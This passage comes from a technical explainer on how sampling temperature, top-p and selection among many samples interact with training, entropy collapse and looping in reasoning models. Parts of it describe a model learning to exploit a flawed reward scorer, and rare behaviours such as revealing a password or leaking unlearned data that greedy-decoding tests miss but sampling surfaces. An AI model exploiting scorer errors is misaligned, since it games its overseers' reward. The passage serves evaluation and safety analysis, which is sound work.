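Only the first of the trained versions ran at its own training temperature, and it had the lowest score of the three on every test. Training with a sampler therefore does not necessarily give the best performance with it. Liu and colleagues attribute the result to exploration, since the model rarely tried anything new when trained at 0.6. They suggest that when trained at 1.0, it made so many mistakes early on that training pushed it back towards safe choices. They recommend choosing the temperature that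 keeps the adjusted entropy near 0.3.

The three runs' adjusted entropies did not converge, though they should have if the runs had been heading for the same target distribution. But the recipe had no divergence penalty, so no firm prediction follows from the formula. A proper test would be to run each trained model at several temperatures. Liu and colleagues varied the running temperature only for the model before reinforcement learning, where raising it from 0.6 to 1.0 lowered the score by 3.0 points on AIME 2025 and by less than a point on each of the other benchmarks.

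Dang, Lan and colleagues (2026) come closer to the conditions of the derivation in *Temperature as a Meta-Policy*. Their method, TAMPO, includes the divergence penalty and applies the sampling temperature in the loss. For comparison, they trained three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model at fixed temperatures of 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5, and tested each at 1.0. If the target probabilities for two options were 0.9 and 0.1, the better option's probability at test would be 0.88, 0.93 and 0.96 respectively, so the version trained at 1.5 should give the least varied answers.

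The three models' single-attempt accuracy, averaged over five mathematics tests, was 42.0, 41.6 and 42.6 percent. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts was 60.8, 61.1 and 62.1 percent, so there was no sign of lost variety at 1.5. But this measure depends on skill as well as variety, and after 200 training steps all three models may still have been far from the optimum. One of the five tests is also so small that a single problem is worth 3.3 points.

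Accuracy can stay nearly the same even when the distribution changes a lot. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), a small Qwen model learned from a teacher that scored the model's own samples. Accuracy was 35.4 percent when the sampling and the teacher's scoring both used a temperature of 0.6, and 35.3 percent when both used 1.1. It fell to 32.3 percent when the model sampled at 1.1 and the teacher scored at 0.6.

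### Entropy collapse

Reinforcement learning often causes entropy collapse, in which a model's entropy falls until its answers to a given question are nearly all alike and it stops discovering new ones. The penalised objective doesn't require this collapse. Fan and colleagues show that if all correct answers earn the same reward, training with unlimited samples would never lower the probability of any of them.

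Real training scores only a few answers to each question. Suppose a model assigns 60 percent probability to one correct method, 10 percent to another correct method and 30 percent to a wrong one. A group of eight samples will miss the rarer correct method 43 percent of the time. If the group contains five answers using the common method and three wrong answers, and β is 0.5, the best distribution for that group gives the common method 77 percent and the rarer one 8 percent. The rarer method's probability falls only because the decoder didn't draw it. Over many updates the method can disappear, and Fan and colleagues find that this decline can spread to related questions, because the model uses the same weights for all questions.

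Raising the sampling temperature makes rare answers more likely to appear and can steady training, but it doesn't always stop the collapse on its own. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports early instability at a temperature of 0.6 and steadier training at 1.2. In *SCOPE-RL* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B at several temperatures with GRPO, the common algorithm that compares each answer with its group's average, and entropy fell steadily at every temperature.

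They then added 64 extra answers to each batch of 4,096 and separated the correct ones from the wrong ones. Correct answers sampled at a high temperature raised the model's entropy, while wrong answers sampled at a high temperature made it fall faster. Sampling at a low temperature reversed both effects. This pattern arises because they sampled the extra answers at temperature T but computed the loss on them at T = 1.

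Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, work out the general case. If every sampled token gets the same push c, the average change in the logits is proportional to

c × (the sampler's probabilities − the model's probabilities)

When the decoder samples from the model's own distribution, the difference is zero and a constant push has no average effect. In the earlier three-token example, the model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1. Sampling at T = 0.5 makes the differences +0.20, −0.13 and −0.07. A positive push then raises A's logit and lowers the others, which reduces entropy, and a negative push does the reverse. Sampling at T = 2 makes the differences −0.16, +0.06 and +0.10, so a positive push flattens the model's distribution. The paper proves that a positive push lowers entropy for every sampler sharper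 than the model, including top-p, and raises it for every flatter one.

The pushes within a group usually add up to zero across answers, but the average push per token can differ from zero because answers vary in length. For example, in a group of eight, three correct answers might get +0.625 each and five wrong ones −0.375 each. If the correct answers have 1,000 tokens each and the wrong ones 2,000, and every token counts equally, the average push per token is −0.14. When answers are sampled with a top-p cut-off that the loss ignores, this imbalance gradually flattens the model's distribution over tokens.

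The effect can be large. Wang, Steeves and Liu trained a 2-billion-parameter model with truncated sampling and changed only how training treated answers that exceeded the length limit. Entropy fell when they excluded these answers from the loss and rose when they counted them as failures. With exact sampling, the two treatments gave indistinguishable results. In a 9-billion-parameter model, applying the sampling cut-off in the loss as well raised accuracy by 8.8 percentage points after ten steps.

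*SCOPE-RL* uses the mismatch deliberately. It measures the model's entropy and adds a few correct answers sampled above T = 1 when entropy is too low, or below T = 1 when it is too high. This kept entropy near a chosen level and raised average accuracy on seven mathematics tests by 3.2 percentage points over plain GRPO. The training program makes these adjustments, and the model receives only the resulting updates.

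### Models that set their own temperature

TAMPO also puts the choice of temperature outside the model. It keeps a list of ten temperatures from 0.6 to 1.5 and calculates which one would have made each sampled answer most probable, much as Mikhaylovskiy's estimator does. Temperatures gain weight when they favour good answers and lose it when they favour bad ones. After a warm-up at 1.0, it gave the most weight to temperatures around 1.3, then gradually shifted to lower ones. TAMPO beat the best fixed temperature by 1.9 percentage points on single attempts. The list is discarded once training ends.

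In *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) give the model some control over its temperature. Before each token, a small added network uses the main network's final activations to decide whether to change the temperature and, if so, to pick a new value between 0.6 and 1.5. Both networks learn from whether the final answer is correct.

On mathematics problems, the small network learned to raise the temperature where the reasoning could branch, at words such as "assume", "consider" and "different", and to lower it during calculations and in the final answer. On average, the temperature fell over the course of an answer and was higher on harder problems. With the network setting the temperature, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 40.9 percent on six tests, compared with 39.6 percent at the best fixed temperature.

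*Beyond Temperature* (2026), a student project at UC Berkeley, freezes the main network entirely and trains an add-on with about 525,000 parameters. The add-on can stretch or compress the likely and unlikely parts of a distribution by different amounts, but it can't change the ranking of tokens. After training, it barely changed the distribution at most positions. Half of the total change fell on fewer than one in a thousand tokens, typically where a new step of reasoning began and the model was moderately confident.

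When the reward was for single correct answers, the strongest changes flattened the distribution at these points, in line with what Zhou and colleagues found. Rewarding success in any of several attempts had the opposite effect. With the single-answer reward, the add-on raised the average accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter base model from 23 percent, at its best fixed temperature, to 52 percent, compared with 53 percent for ordinary reinforcement learning on all the weights. For this small model, changing how the decoder sampled was enough to get most of the gain from reinforcement learning.

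### Does the model need to represent its sampler?

None of these results requires the model to know its sampling temperature. In pretraining, the temperature is a fixed part of the loss calculation. In reinforcement learning at a constant temperature, a change in the scale of the logits is enough. The temperature can't even be recovered from the weights, because a gap of 1.32 between two logits could come from training at temperature 0.6 towards a probability of 90 percent or at 1.0 towards 79 percent.

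Learned temperature control doesn't require a language model to learn about its sampler. The frozen network in the Berkeley project can't have learned anything about the add-on, which used signs of uncertainty already present in the network's activations. In Zhou and colleagues' system, the main network keeps learning but doesn't receive the chosen temperature as an input. The small network needs information about where variety helps, which depends on the problem rather than the decoder.

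Training could favour a representation of the sampler if the temperature varied between answers and the loss accounted for it. To give one of two options a 90 percent probability at both temperatures, a model would need a logit gap of 1.32 at 0.6 and 3.30 at 1.5. It can't make this adjustment at the first token, but later it could estimate the temperature from its own text. TAMPO and the system by Zhou and colleagues both vary the temperature between answers, which creates some incentive to learn the adjustment. Accuracy scores can't show whether a model has learned it.

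Comparing logits could show whether a model has learned to compensate for its sampling temperature. Researchers could train one copy of a model at a fixed temperature and another at varying temperatures, give both the same passages sampled at low and high temperatures, and measure how confidently each predicts the next token. G. and Lindsey found that a base model becomes more confident after low-temperature text. A copy that had learned to compensate would become less confident after low-temperature text and more confident after high-temperature text.

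## Does training for selection among many samples change how a model answers?

A model could learn to estimate its temperature from its own text, but selection among several answers leaves no evidence in any one of them. A model can therefore adapt to selection only if it is trained for a particular selection procedure or the prompt describes the procedure. Adapting can improve results, because the best way to answer a question once isn't always the best way to answer it several times.

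### One attempt or several

Suppose a certain kind of question has two plausible answers, A and B. A is right for 60 percent of these questions and B for the other 40 percent, and the model has no way of telling which questions are which. If the model answers A with probability q, a single attempt succeeds with probability

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q)

This is highest when the model always answers A, which gives 0.6.

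Now let the model make two separate attempts, and let a perfect checker return a correct answer if there is one. A model that always answers A gains nothing from its second attempt. The chance of success is

0.6 × (1 − (1 − q)²) + 0.4 × (1 − q²)

The total peaks at 0.76 when q = 0.6, but a single attempt by the same model succeeds only 52 percent of the time.

| How often the model answers A | One attempt | Two attempts, perfect checker | Majority vote of three |
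|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 60% | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

With more checked attempts, the best mix moves closer to an even split. For eight attempts, the best mix is 51 percent A. At least one of the eight attempts then succeeds 99.6 percent of the time, but a single attempt succeeds only 50 percent of the time.

Under majority voting, as with a single attempt, the best strategy is always to answer A. But a model that sometimes answers B loses little when the vote is large. If it answers A 60 percent of the time, A wins about 98 percent of votes among 101 answers, and the success rate is 0.596. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) point out in *Compute Aligned Training* that a correct answer with a probability of 0.35 will probably win a vote if the next most likely answer has a probability of 0.1. Ordinary training keeps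 pushing the correct answer's probability towards 1, although this barely affects the result of the vote.

The same conflict arises when answers earn graded scores. *RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares a model that always scores 6 with one whose scores vary but average 5. If the second model scores 0 or 10 with equal probability, the better of two attempts averages 7.5, so it wins under best-of-2 despite its lower average on single attempts.

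### Mentioning or showing the other attempts

If the model could coordinate its two attempts, it would answer A first and B second and always succeed, which is better than any mix in the table. Separate attempts can't be coordinated this way, so they reach only 0.76.

Asking for variety in the prompt doesn't help much. *NoveltyBench* (2025) reports that diversity across separate samples rose only marginally when the prompt told models to give each user a novel answer. It rose more when models could see their earlier answers and had to give a different one. In *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, Troshin and Fokkens (2025) also got more varied answers of comparable quality by having a model write several in one pass, or one at a time while seeing the earlier ones.

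Training can make a prompt more effective. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), researchers trained a new token to stand for diversity and tested it on a game in which a Gemma model had to guess a hidden number from 1 to 9. A model that could see its earlier guesses would need nine at most, but this model made each guess separately. Separate guesses can repeat, so even perfectly random guessing finds the number within ten tries only 69 percent of the time. Without the token, the model did much worse than that. Adding the token to the prompt made its guesses more varied and greatly improved its chances.

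Most training for selection changes the model's weights without using a signal of this kind, so the model answers the same way whether the developer draws one answer or a hundred.

### Why pass@k training favours hard prompts

If a model solves a prompt with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k training maximises the average of this quantity over all prompts. Its derivative with respect to p is

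k(1 − p)^(k−1)

This is the weight that a prompt receives, compared with a weight of 1 in ordinary reinforcement learning. For k = 8, a prompt that the model solves 5 percent of the time has a weight of 5.6, and one that it solves half the time has a weight of 0.06. The weight falls below 1 once the model solves the prompt more than about 26 percent of the time. When p = 0.5, at least one of eight attempts succeeds 99.6 percent of the time, so raising p further gains almost nothing.

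A high weight doesn't guarantee that the model learns anything, because training still has to find a correct answer. In *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) credit each answer with the difference it makes to its group's result. Under pass@k with right-or-wrong scoring, an answer earns credit only if it is the only correct one in its group. With k = 8, a group has exactly one correct answer 39 percent of the time if the model solves the prompt in one of eight attempts on average, 7 percent if it solves it in one of a hundred, and 3 percent if it solves it in half. Pass@k training therefore learns most from prompts that the model solves about once in k attempts. Under majority voting, an answer makes a difference only when the vote is close.

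Such sparse credit makes training noisy. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, found that a leading method never gives an answer a negative weight in the update, even one that adds nothing to its group. They subtracted a baseline so that the weights in each group add up to zero. This cut the noise in the updates by 77 percent for a small Llama model and raised its average pass@256 on five mathematics tests by 2.4 percent.

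### Fine-tuning for best-of-N

Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, introduced the general approach of training a model so that the answer chosen from N is good, rather than training it to give one good answer. Choosing the highest-scoring answer is an abrupt step that ordinary gradient methods can't differentiate, so the researchers replaced it with a smooth approximation, in which an answer's probability grows with how often it beats the model's other answers. For right-or-wrong scores, they derived an exact formula that gives more weight to correct answers to hard prompts.

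The experiments used Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and the MATH benchmark of competition problems. One version used a learned scorer to choose among 32 answers during training, then rewarded the chosen answer if it was correct. This raised best-of-32 accuracy from 26.8 to 30.8 percent. Another version chose and rewarded answers by correctness, which raised pass@32 from 60 to 67 percent. On a programming test, fine-tuning for selection raised pass@16 from 61.6 to 67.1 percent, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 59.8 percent.

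The model trained with the learned scorer also improved on single attempts, from 22 percent before fine-tuning to 26 percent after. This doesn't necessarily contradict the two-answer example. Fine-tuning can make a model better at mathematics and so improve both measures, even if a different objective would have raised single-attempt accuracy further.

Comparisons between training objectives show more clearly that training for success within many attempts can lower accuracy on a single attempt. Ousherovitch and Tewari fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on MATH answers. With ordinary fine-tuning, it solved 15.8 percent of problems on one attempt and 59.8 percent within 64. With fine-tuning for 64 attempts, it solved 13.5 and 67.6 percent. Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B on competitive programming. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it solved 26.2 percent of the test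 problems on one attempt and 39.8 percent within 100. With training for pass@8, which counts a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds, it solved 20.6 and 51.8 percent.

Performance on single attempts doesn't always fall, however. When Tang and colleagues used a more elaborate algorithm and a slightly altered pass@8 objective, the model's single-attempt score was 21.6 percent on the validation set, compared with 20.0 percent for ordinary training, but 22.6 percent on the test set, compared with 24.9 percent.

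Training for a majority vote should conflict less with single-attempt accuracy, since the same answer is best for both. In a separate experiment that included worked solutions, Ousherovitch and Tewari found that training for a vote among 16 answers raised the accuracy of a 64-answer vote from 23.9 to 26.2 percent. Single-attempt accuracy went from 21.9 to 22.4 percent. The standard errors are almost 2 percentage points, so the single-attempt gain may be noise, but there is no sign of a loss.

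### How helping one prompt can hurt another

Pass@k training can lower single-attempt accuracy, even though both measures rise with p on any one prompt and the weight k(1 − p)^(k−1) is never negative. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) attributes the conflict to averaging over prompts. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that helps with one can hurt another. If updates that help with hard prompts hurt the others, giving the hard prompts more weight can reduce average accuracy.

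The two-answer example is an extreme case of such interference. The model can't distinguish the questions where A is right from those where B is right, so any change that helps on one kind hurts equally on the other. Suppose it currently answers A 80 percent of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning weights each kind of question by how common it is, so the push towards A is 0.6 and the push towards B is 0.4. With k = 2, the questions where A is right are also weighted by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, and those where B is right by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. The push towards A becomes 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the push towards B becomes 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64. The model therefore moves towards answering A 60 percent of the time, which raises its two-attempt success from 0.72 to 0.76 but lowers its single-attempt success from 0.56 to 0.52.

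Real prompts are easier to tell apart, so Barakat and colleagues measured how much they interfere. For each of two reasoning models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, they selected MATH problems that the model solved either nearly always or almost never. They then calculated whether a small update that helped with one problem would raise or lower average accuracy across the selection. Updates for the hard problems tended to lower it. The 7-billion-parameter model had only 29 hard problems and 627 easy ones, but pass@k weighted the hard ones so heavily that they determined the direction of the combined update, which would have reduced single-attempt accuracy.

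This test made interference easier to find because it left out problems of medium difficulty, which would have diluted the effect of the hardest ones. The calculation also covered only the final layer's parameters. In a more convincing second experiment, Barakat and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for pass@8 in five separate runs and tested it on 500 new problems.

| Training step | One attempt | Eight attempts | Agreement between the two objectives |
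|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1% | 83.8% | +0.03 |
| 125 | 69.8% | 84.5% | −0.07 |
| 250 | 69.2% | 85.0% | −0.15 |
| 375 | 68.5% | 85.0% | −0.13 |
| 500 | 67.7% | 85.5% | −0.25 |

The last column compares the directions in which the two objectives would change the weights, from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite directions). The directions were already in conflict at the first checkpoint after training began, and single-attempt accuracy kept falling after that, as the explanation predicts. Other features of the training may have contributed to the decline, because the comparison is with the starting model rather than a model trained for single attempts.

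### Spreading the weight more evenly

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes an objective, MaxRL, that favours hard prompts without ignoring easy ones. It starts from log p, where p is the chance of a correct answer. Minimising log loss would maximise log p if log loss could be applied directly. The gradient of log p equals the pass@1 gradient plus half the pass@2 gradient, a third of the pass@3 gradient and so on. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the first term, while MaxRL uses more terms as the number of sampled answers grows.

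This takes a one-line change that divides each push by the group's average reward. In the earlier example with three correct answers out of eight, the push for each correct answer grows from +0.625 to +1.67. If only one answer is correct, its push grows from +0.875 to +7.

The next table compares how much weight each objective gives to prompts of different difficulty. GRPO here means the common version, which divides the pushes by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

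| Chance of solving the prompt | Ordinary | GRPO | Pass@8 | MaxRL with eight terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 6.7 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 0.06 | 2.0 |
| 95% | 1 | 4.6 | 0.000000006 | 1.1 |

Pass@8 and MaxRL treat hard prompts similarly, but pass@8 gives almost no weight to prompts that the model nearly always solves, while MaxRL gives every prompt a weight of at least 1. If training on hard prompts makes the model worse at these easy ones, pass@8 does little to correct this until performance has dropped considerably.

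The researchers trained two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. On four tests, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on single attempts. With many attempts, it beat both GRPO and the base model in seven of the eight combinations of model and test. With a perfect checker, the MaxRL models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than the GRPO models to reach the same coverage.

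These results show that a better objective can improve on GRPO by both measures, but the conflict between them remains. In the two-answer example, single-attempt success still falls from 0.6 to 0.56 when two terms are kept and the model answers A 80 percent of the time, and to 0.52 when all terms are kept and it answers A 60 percent of the time. MaxRL can reduce avoidable interference between prompts, but when the model is truly uncertain, no objective can make one mix of answers best for every number of attempts. MaxRL also works only with right-or-wrong rewards.

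### When the scorer makes mistakes

The discussion of checked attempts so far assumes a perfect checker. When the checker is imperfect, more attempts also mean more chances to find a wrong answer that scores well.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) gives a formula for a scorer that only approves or rejects. Suppose the model is right 20 percent of the time, and the scorer approves 90 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones. Then 18 percent of all answers are right and approved, and 8 percent are wrong and approved, so 69 percent of approved answers are right. Best-of-4 accuracy is 49 percent and best-of-16 accuracy is 69 percent, and further attempts add almost nothing. On a harder question that the model gets right only 2 percent of the time, only 16 percent of the answers the same scorer approves are right. Pass@k training gives the most weight to these harder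 questions, so if the scorer also supplies the training reward, its false approvals could do the most harm there.

A scorer that gives graded marks can make accuracy fall as N grows. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show that whether accuracy falls depends on the scorer's highest marks. With N = 64, the chosen answer comes from the top 1 percent of the scorer's ranking nearly half the time. A scorer can therefore rank most answers well and still be unreliable for best-of-64.

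The outcome also depends on how the errors are distributed. If they follow a bell curve of constant width, an extremely high mark is good evidence of quality, and accuracy keeps rising with N. If the chance of an error shrinks exponentially with its size, which makes huge errors more common than under a bell curve, accuracy levels off but stays above that of a random choice. If the chance shrinks even more slowly, an extreme mark mostly reflects an extreme error, and accuracy eventually becomes no better than that of a random choice. It can become worse if the scorer makes its largest errors on bad answers.

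Gui and colleagues then tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of the answers was better than average. All six exceptions involved writing code. For three of those reward models, the highest-scoring of 32 programs was less likely to be correct than one picked at random, by 8 to 17 percentage points. A fourth did best with only two programs to choose from. Serious failures were rare in this collection, but they affected a large reward model from NVIDIA as well as small ones.

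Chow and colleagues found that with their own learned scorer, best-of-N accuracy usually fell as N grew, even though pass@N rose steadily. Accuracy fell faster at higher temperatures, which they attribute to the model producing more bad answers, some of which the scorer mistakes for good ones. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) argues that a reward model has seen few examples of answers that the language model rarely gives, so it is more likely to misjudge them.

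Selection can exploit a scorer in this way without any change to the model. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that the chance of finding a rare exploit depends on its probability in the original model and on the number of draws. If one answer in a thousand contains a trick that earns the highest mark, best-of-32 will return it about 3 percent of the time and best-of-1,000 about 63 percent. Best-of-N can make any answer at most N times as likely. Training has no such limit, because each update can build on the last until the trick becomes the model's usual answer.

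The effect of training with a flawed scorer depends on how the scorer is used. When Chow and colleagues used their learned scorer as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, the model did poorly, probably because it learned to exploit the scorer's errors. When the same scorer only chose among the answers and the reward depended on whether the chosen answer was correct, the model had to produce answers that the scorer would judge correctly. That model had the strongest best-of-32 results in the study and outperformed models trained with a perfect checker, which had not encountered the scorer's mistakes during training.

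## Can behaviour be absent under one decoding method and appear under another?

Best-of-N selection can find an answer that a model gives only once in a thousand attempts, without any change to the model. Decoding settings can have a similar effect when only one answer is sampled, so a behaviour that never occurs at one temperature may be common at another. The arithmetic of sampling is enough to explain this difference.

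### A token with a probability of 5 percent

Suppose a model can begin its answer with one of two tokens. At temperature T = 1, the first has probability 0.95 and leads to an ordinary answer. The second has probability 0.05 and leads to a behaviour that a tester wants to find, such as revealing a password. The odds against the behaviour at temperature T are 19^(1/T) to 1, which is 19 to 1 at T = 1.

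| Decoding | Chance in one answer | Chance of at least one case in 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 0% |
| T = 1, top-p 0.95 | 0% | 0% |
| T = 0.5 | 0.3% | 24% |
| T = 1 | 5% | 99% |
| T = 1.5 | 12% | Almost 100% |

The top-p cut-off removes the behaviour because the more likely token reaches a cumulative probability of 0.95 on its own. If the developer raises p to 0.96, the decoder keeps both tokens and the behaviour returns at its full rate of 5 percent. As in the three-token example, the logits are the same in every row, and the change in behaviour doesn't require the model to have any information about its decoder.

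A behaviour can also appear reliably under greedy decoding but rarely under high-temperature sampling. If a model has memorised a 200-token passage and gives each correct next token a probability of 0.99, greedy decoding always reproduces the passage exactly. Sampling reproduces it 98 percent of the time at T = 0.5, 13 percent at T = 1 and about 0.01 percent at T = 1.5. Raising the temperature tends to make behaviours that start with an unlikely token more common and behaviours that need a long run of likely tokens rarer.

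### Knowledge hidden by greedy decoding

Research on unlearning has a real case of the first kind. Unlearning methods fine-tune a model so that it stops reproducing material such as private or copyrighted text, and researchers usually check the result with greedy decoding. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) drew many samples instead. They asked three models, each trained with a different unlearning method, for the new number of bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. Under greedy decoding, the models replied with irrelevant text, including a website disclaimer and a prayer. With 64 samples at a temperature of 0.2, all three gave the right number, 669, at least once.

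This example is weak evidence on its own, because a comparison model retrained without the material also produced 669 in one of its samples, presumably by guessing. But leakage rose sharply with the number of samples in almost all the tests, including TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, where a lucky guess is less likely.

Reisizadeh and colleagues trace the leaks to an early token that greedy decoding never picks. Once the decoder samples that token, the rest of the sensitive answer has a high probability. But the tokens responsible for the bus number were probably not very rare. In a two-way choice, a token with a probability of 0.05 at T = 1 would appear about once in 2.5 million draws at T = 0.2. A token would need a probability of about 0.29 at T = 1 to have an even chance of appearing in 64 draws at T = 0.2. Greedy decoding can therefore miss an answer that is a close second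 choice.

### Loops

Repetition is the best-studied behaviour that depends on decoding. Holtzman and colleagues described it in GPT-2 and called it neural text degeneration. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with a phrase repeated at least three times. By that measure, 74 percent of GPT-2's passages were repetitive under greedy decoding, 0.7 percent at temperature 0.9 and 0.2 percent at temperature 1. The rate for human-written passages was 0.3 percent.

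Better training data and larger models reduced the problem, but it returned with reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave nine open reasoning models the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions. They collected 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-gram (30 consecutive units of text) at least 20 times. They chose this strict rule because a looser one mostly added false alarms, such as solutions that had good reason to reuse a mathematical expression.

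| Model | Responses that looped under greedy decoding |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 54% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |
| OpenThinker3 1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, the teacher of OpenThinker3 | 4% |

Looping fell in all nine models as the temperature rose. Within each family, larger models looped less. Harder problems usually caused more loops. OpenThinker3 1.5B, for example, looped in 51 percent of its responses to the hardest problems and 13 percent to the easiest. The two Phi-4 models instead looped more on problems they could solve, because they often found the answer and then endlessly repeated a remark about how they would present it.

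The most informative comparison is between OpenThinker3 and QwQ-32B. Developers made OpenThinker3 by distillation, training it as a student on answers written by a larger teacher model, QwQ-32B. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop as often as the teacher, but OpenThinker3 looped in 30 percent of its responses and QwQ-32B in only 4 percent. Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in what the student learned are a major cause of looping.

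*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 700 problems designed to cause loops, running the open models at T = 0.6 with a small penalty on repeated tokens. It counted repeated sentences and, in long calculations, repeated digits. The paper found no clear link between looping and either size or distillation, but in its figures larger models in two families repeated sentences less often. The rate fell from 45 percent at 7 billion parameters to 36 percent at 32 billion for the distilled Qwen models, and from 10 percent at 8 billion to 4 percent at 32 billion for Qwen3. Repeated digits showed no such trend, so size may help with loops in verbal reasoning but not with those in long arithmetic. Closed models looped less. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never looped on AIME 2025, but did so on 5 to 7 percent of the specially designed problems.

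### Why an easy step can beat the right one

Pipis and colleagues prove a simple result, their Proposition 3.1, that shows how a student can loop when its teacher would not. Suppose there are n equally common kinds of situation, each with its own correct next step. In every situation, the teacher takes the correct step with probability 1 − p and an easy step, such as restating a known fact, with probability p. The student can't tell the situations apart, so it has to use the same probabilities in all of them: q_0 for the easy step and q_1 to q_n for the n steps that are each correct in one kind of situation. Its average log loss is

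−p ln q_0 − ((1 − p) / n) × (ln q_1 + … + ln q_n)

The student's probabilities must add up to 1. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one step to another can't reduce the loss, so the ratio of each step's weight in the loss to its probability must be the same number, μ:

p / q_0 = μ

(1 − p) / (n q_i) = μ for every i from 1 to n

This gives q_0 = p / μ and q_i = (1 − p) / (nμ). Adding up all the probabilities gives 1 / μ, which must equal 1, so μ = 1 and

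q_0 = p

q_i = (1 − p) / n

The loss is convex, so there is no other minimum. As in the tea and coffee example, the student's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data. The easy step is equally common in every situation and keeps its full probability, while the n correct steps share the rest.

With p = 0.3 and ten situations, the teacher gives the correct step a probability of 0.7, so greedy decoding from the teacher always makes progress. The student gives each of the ten possible steps 0.07 and the easy step 0.3, so greedy decoding from the student always picks the easy step. If that step leads back to the same point, the student repeats it until it runs out of tokens. Three indistinguishable situations would be enough, because 0.7 / 3 is about 0.23, which is less than 0.3.

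The table shows what temperature does to the student's choice.

| Temperature | Easy step | Any of the other ten steps | The correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 35% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 30% | 70% | 7% |
| 2 | 17% | 83% | 8.3% |
| Limit of infinite T | 9% | 91% | 9.1% |

Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 ends the loop. The student leaves the easy step after one or two attempts instead of about 146, but it mostly goes on to wrong steps. The correct step never reaches 10 percent, compared with 70 percent for the teacher.

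Pipis and colleagues note that the proposition also covers steps several tokens long, because training on each token raises the probability of the whole step. That holds for the probabilities, but greedy decoding chooses one token at a time and doesn't compare whole steps. If all ten correct steps began with "Therefore" and the easy step began with "Wait", greedy decoding would choose "Therefore", because the correct steps give it a combined probability of 0.7. The loop follows directly from the proposition only when the correct steps have different first tokens.

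To see whether a transformer behaves this way, Pipis and colleagues trained small ones on puzzles that list the connections in a network. A start point leads to a hub, and five separate paths run from the hub to different endpoints, one of which is the goal. The training examples were walks that moved towards the goal 70 percent of the time and jumped back to the start the other 30 percent. Only the choice at the hub is hard, because the model has to work out where each path ends before taking it. A model that can't do this should give each path a probability of 0.14 and the jump back 0.3.

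Under greedy decoding, the trained model often went back and forth between the start and the hub. It reached the goal in 5 percent of puzzles, while picking a path at random would have reached it in 20 percent. On puzzles with shorter paths, the same kind of model learned the right choice and did not loop. Smaller networks did loop on the shorter puzzles, returning from the hub to the start an average of 10 times with two layers and 53 times with one, compared with zero for the full twelve. This fits the results on AIME, where smaller models and harder problems usually produced more loops.

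### Repeating the same mistake

A student can also loop when its probabilities are almost right. In another version of the puzzle, each training walk followed one of the five paths, chosen at random, to its end and returned to the start if the path was wrong. A perfect student would give each path a probability of 0.2, but the trained model typically gave one path about 0.21. This small difference barely affects sampling at T = 1, but greedy decoding picks that path every time, so it loops if the path is wrong.

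The errors were correlated over time, with the same option ranking first on 80 percent of consecutive visits to the hub. Under greedy decoding, the model took its most frequent path about 12 times per puzzle and reached the goal in only 44 percent of puzzles. The errors would have done little harm if the top-ranked option had changed at random on each visit, because the model would then have found the goal after about five attempts on average.

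The second-ranked option also kept its rank on 60 percent of consecutive visits, although greedy decoding had not selected it, so the model wasn't simply copying its last choice. The researchers then changed the training walks to favour untried paths. A model trained on these walks never repeated a path under greedy decoding and solved every puzzle.

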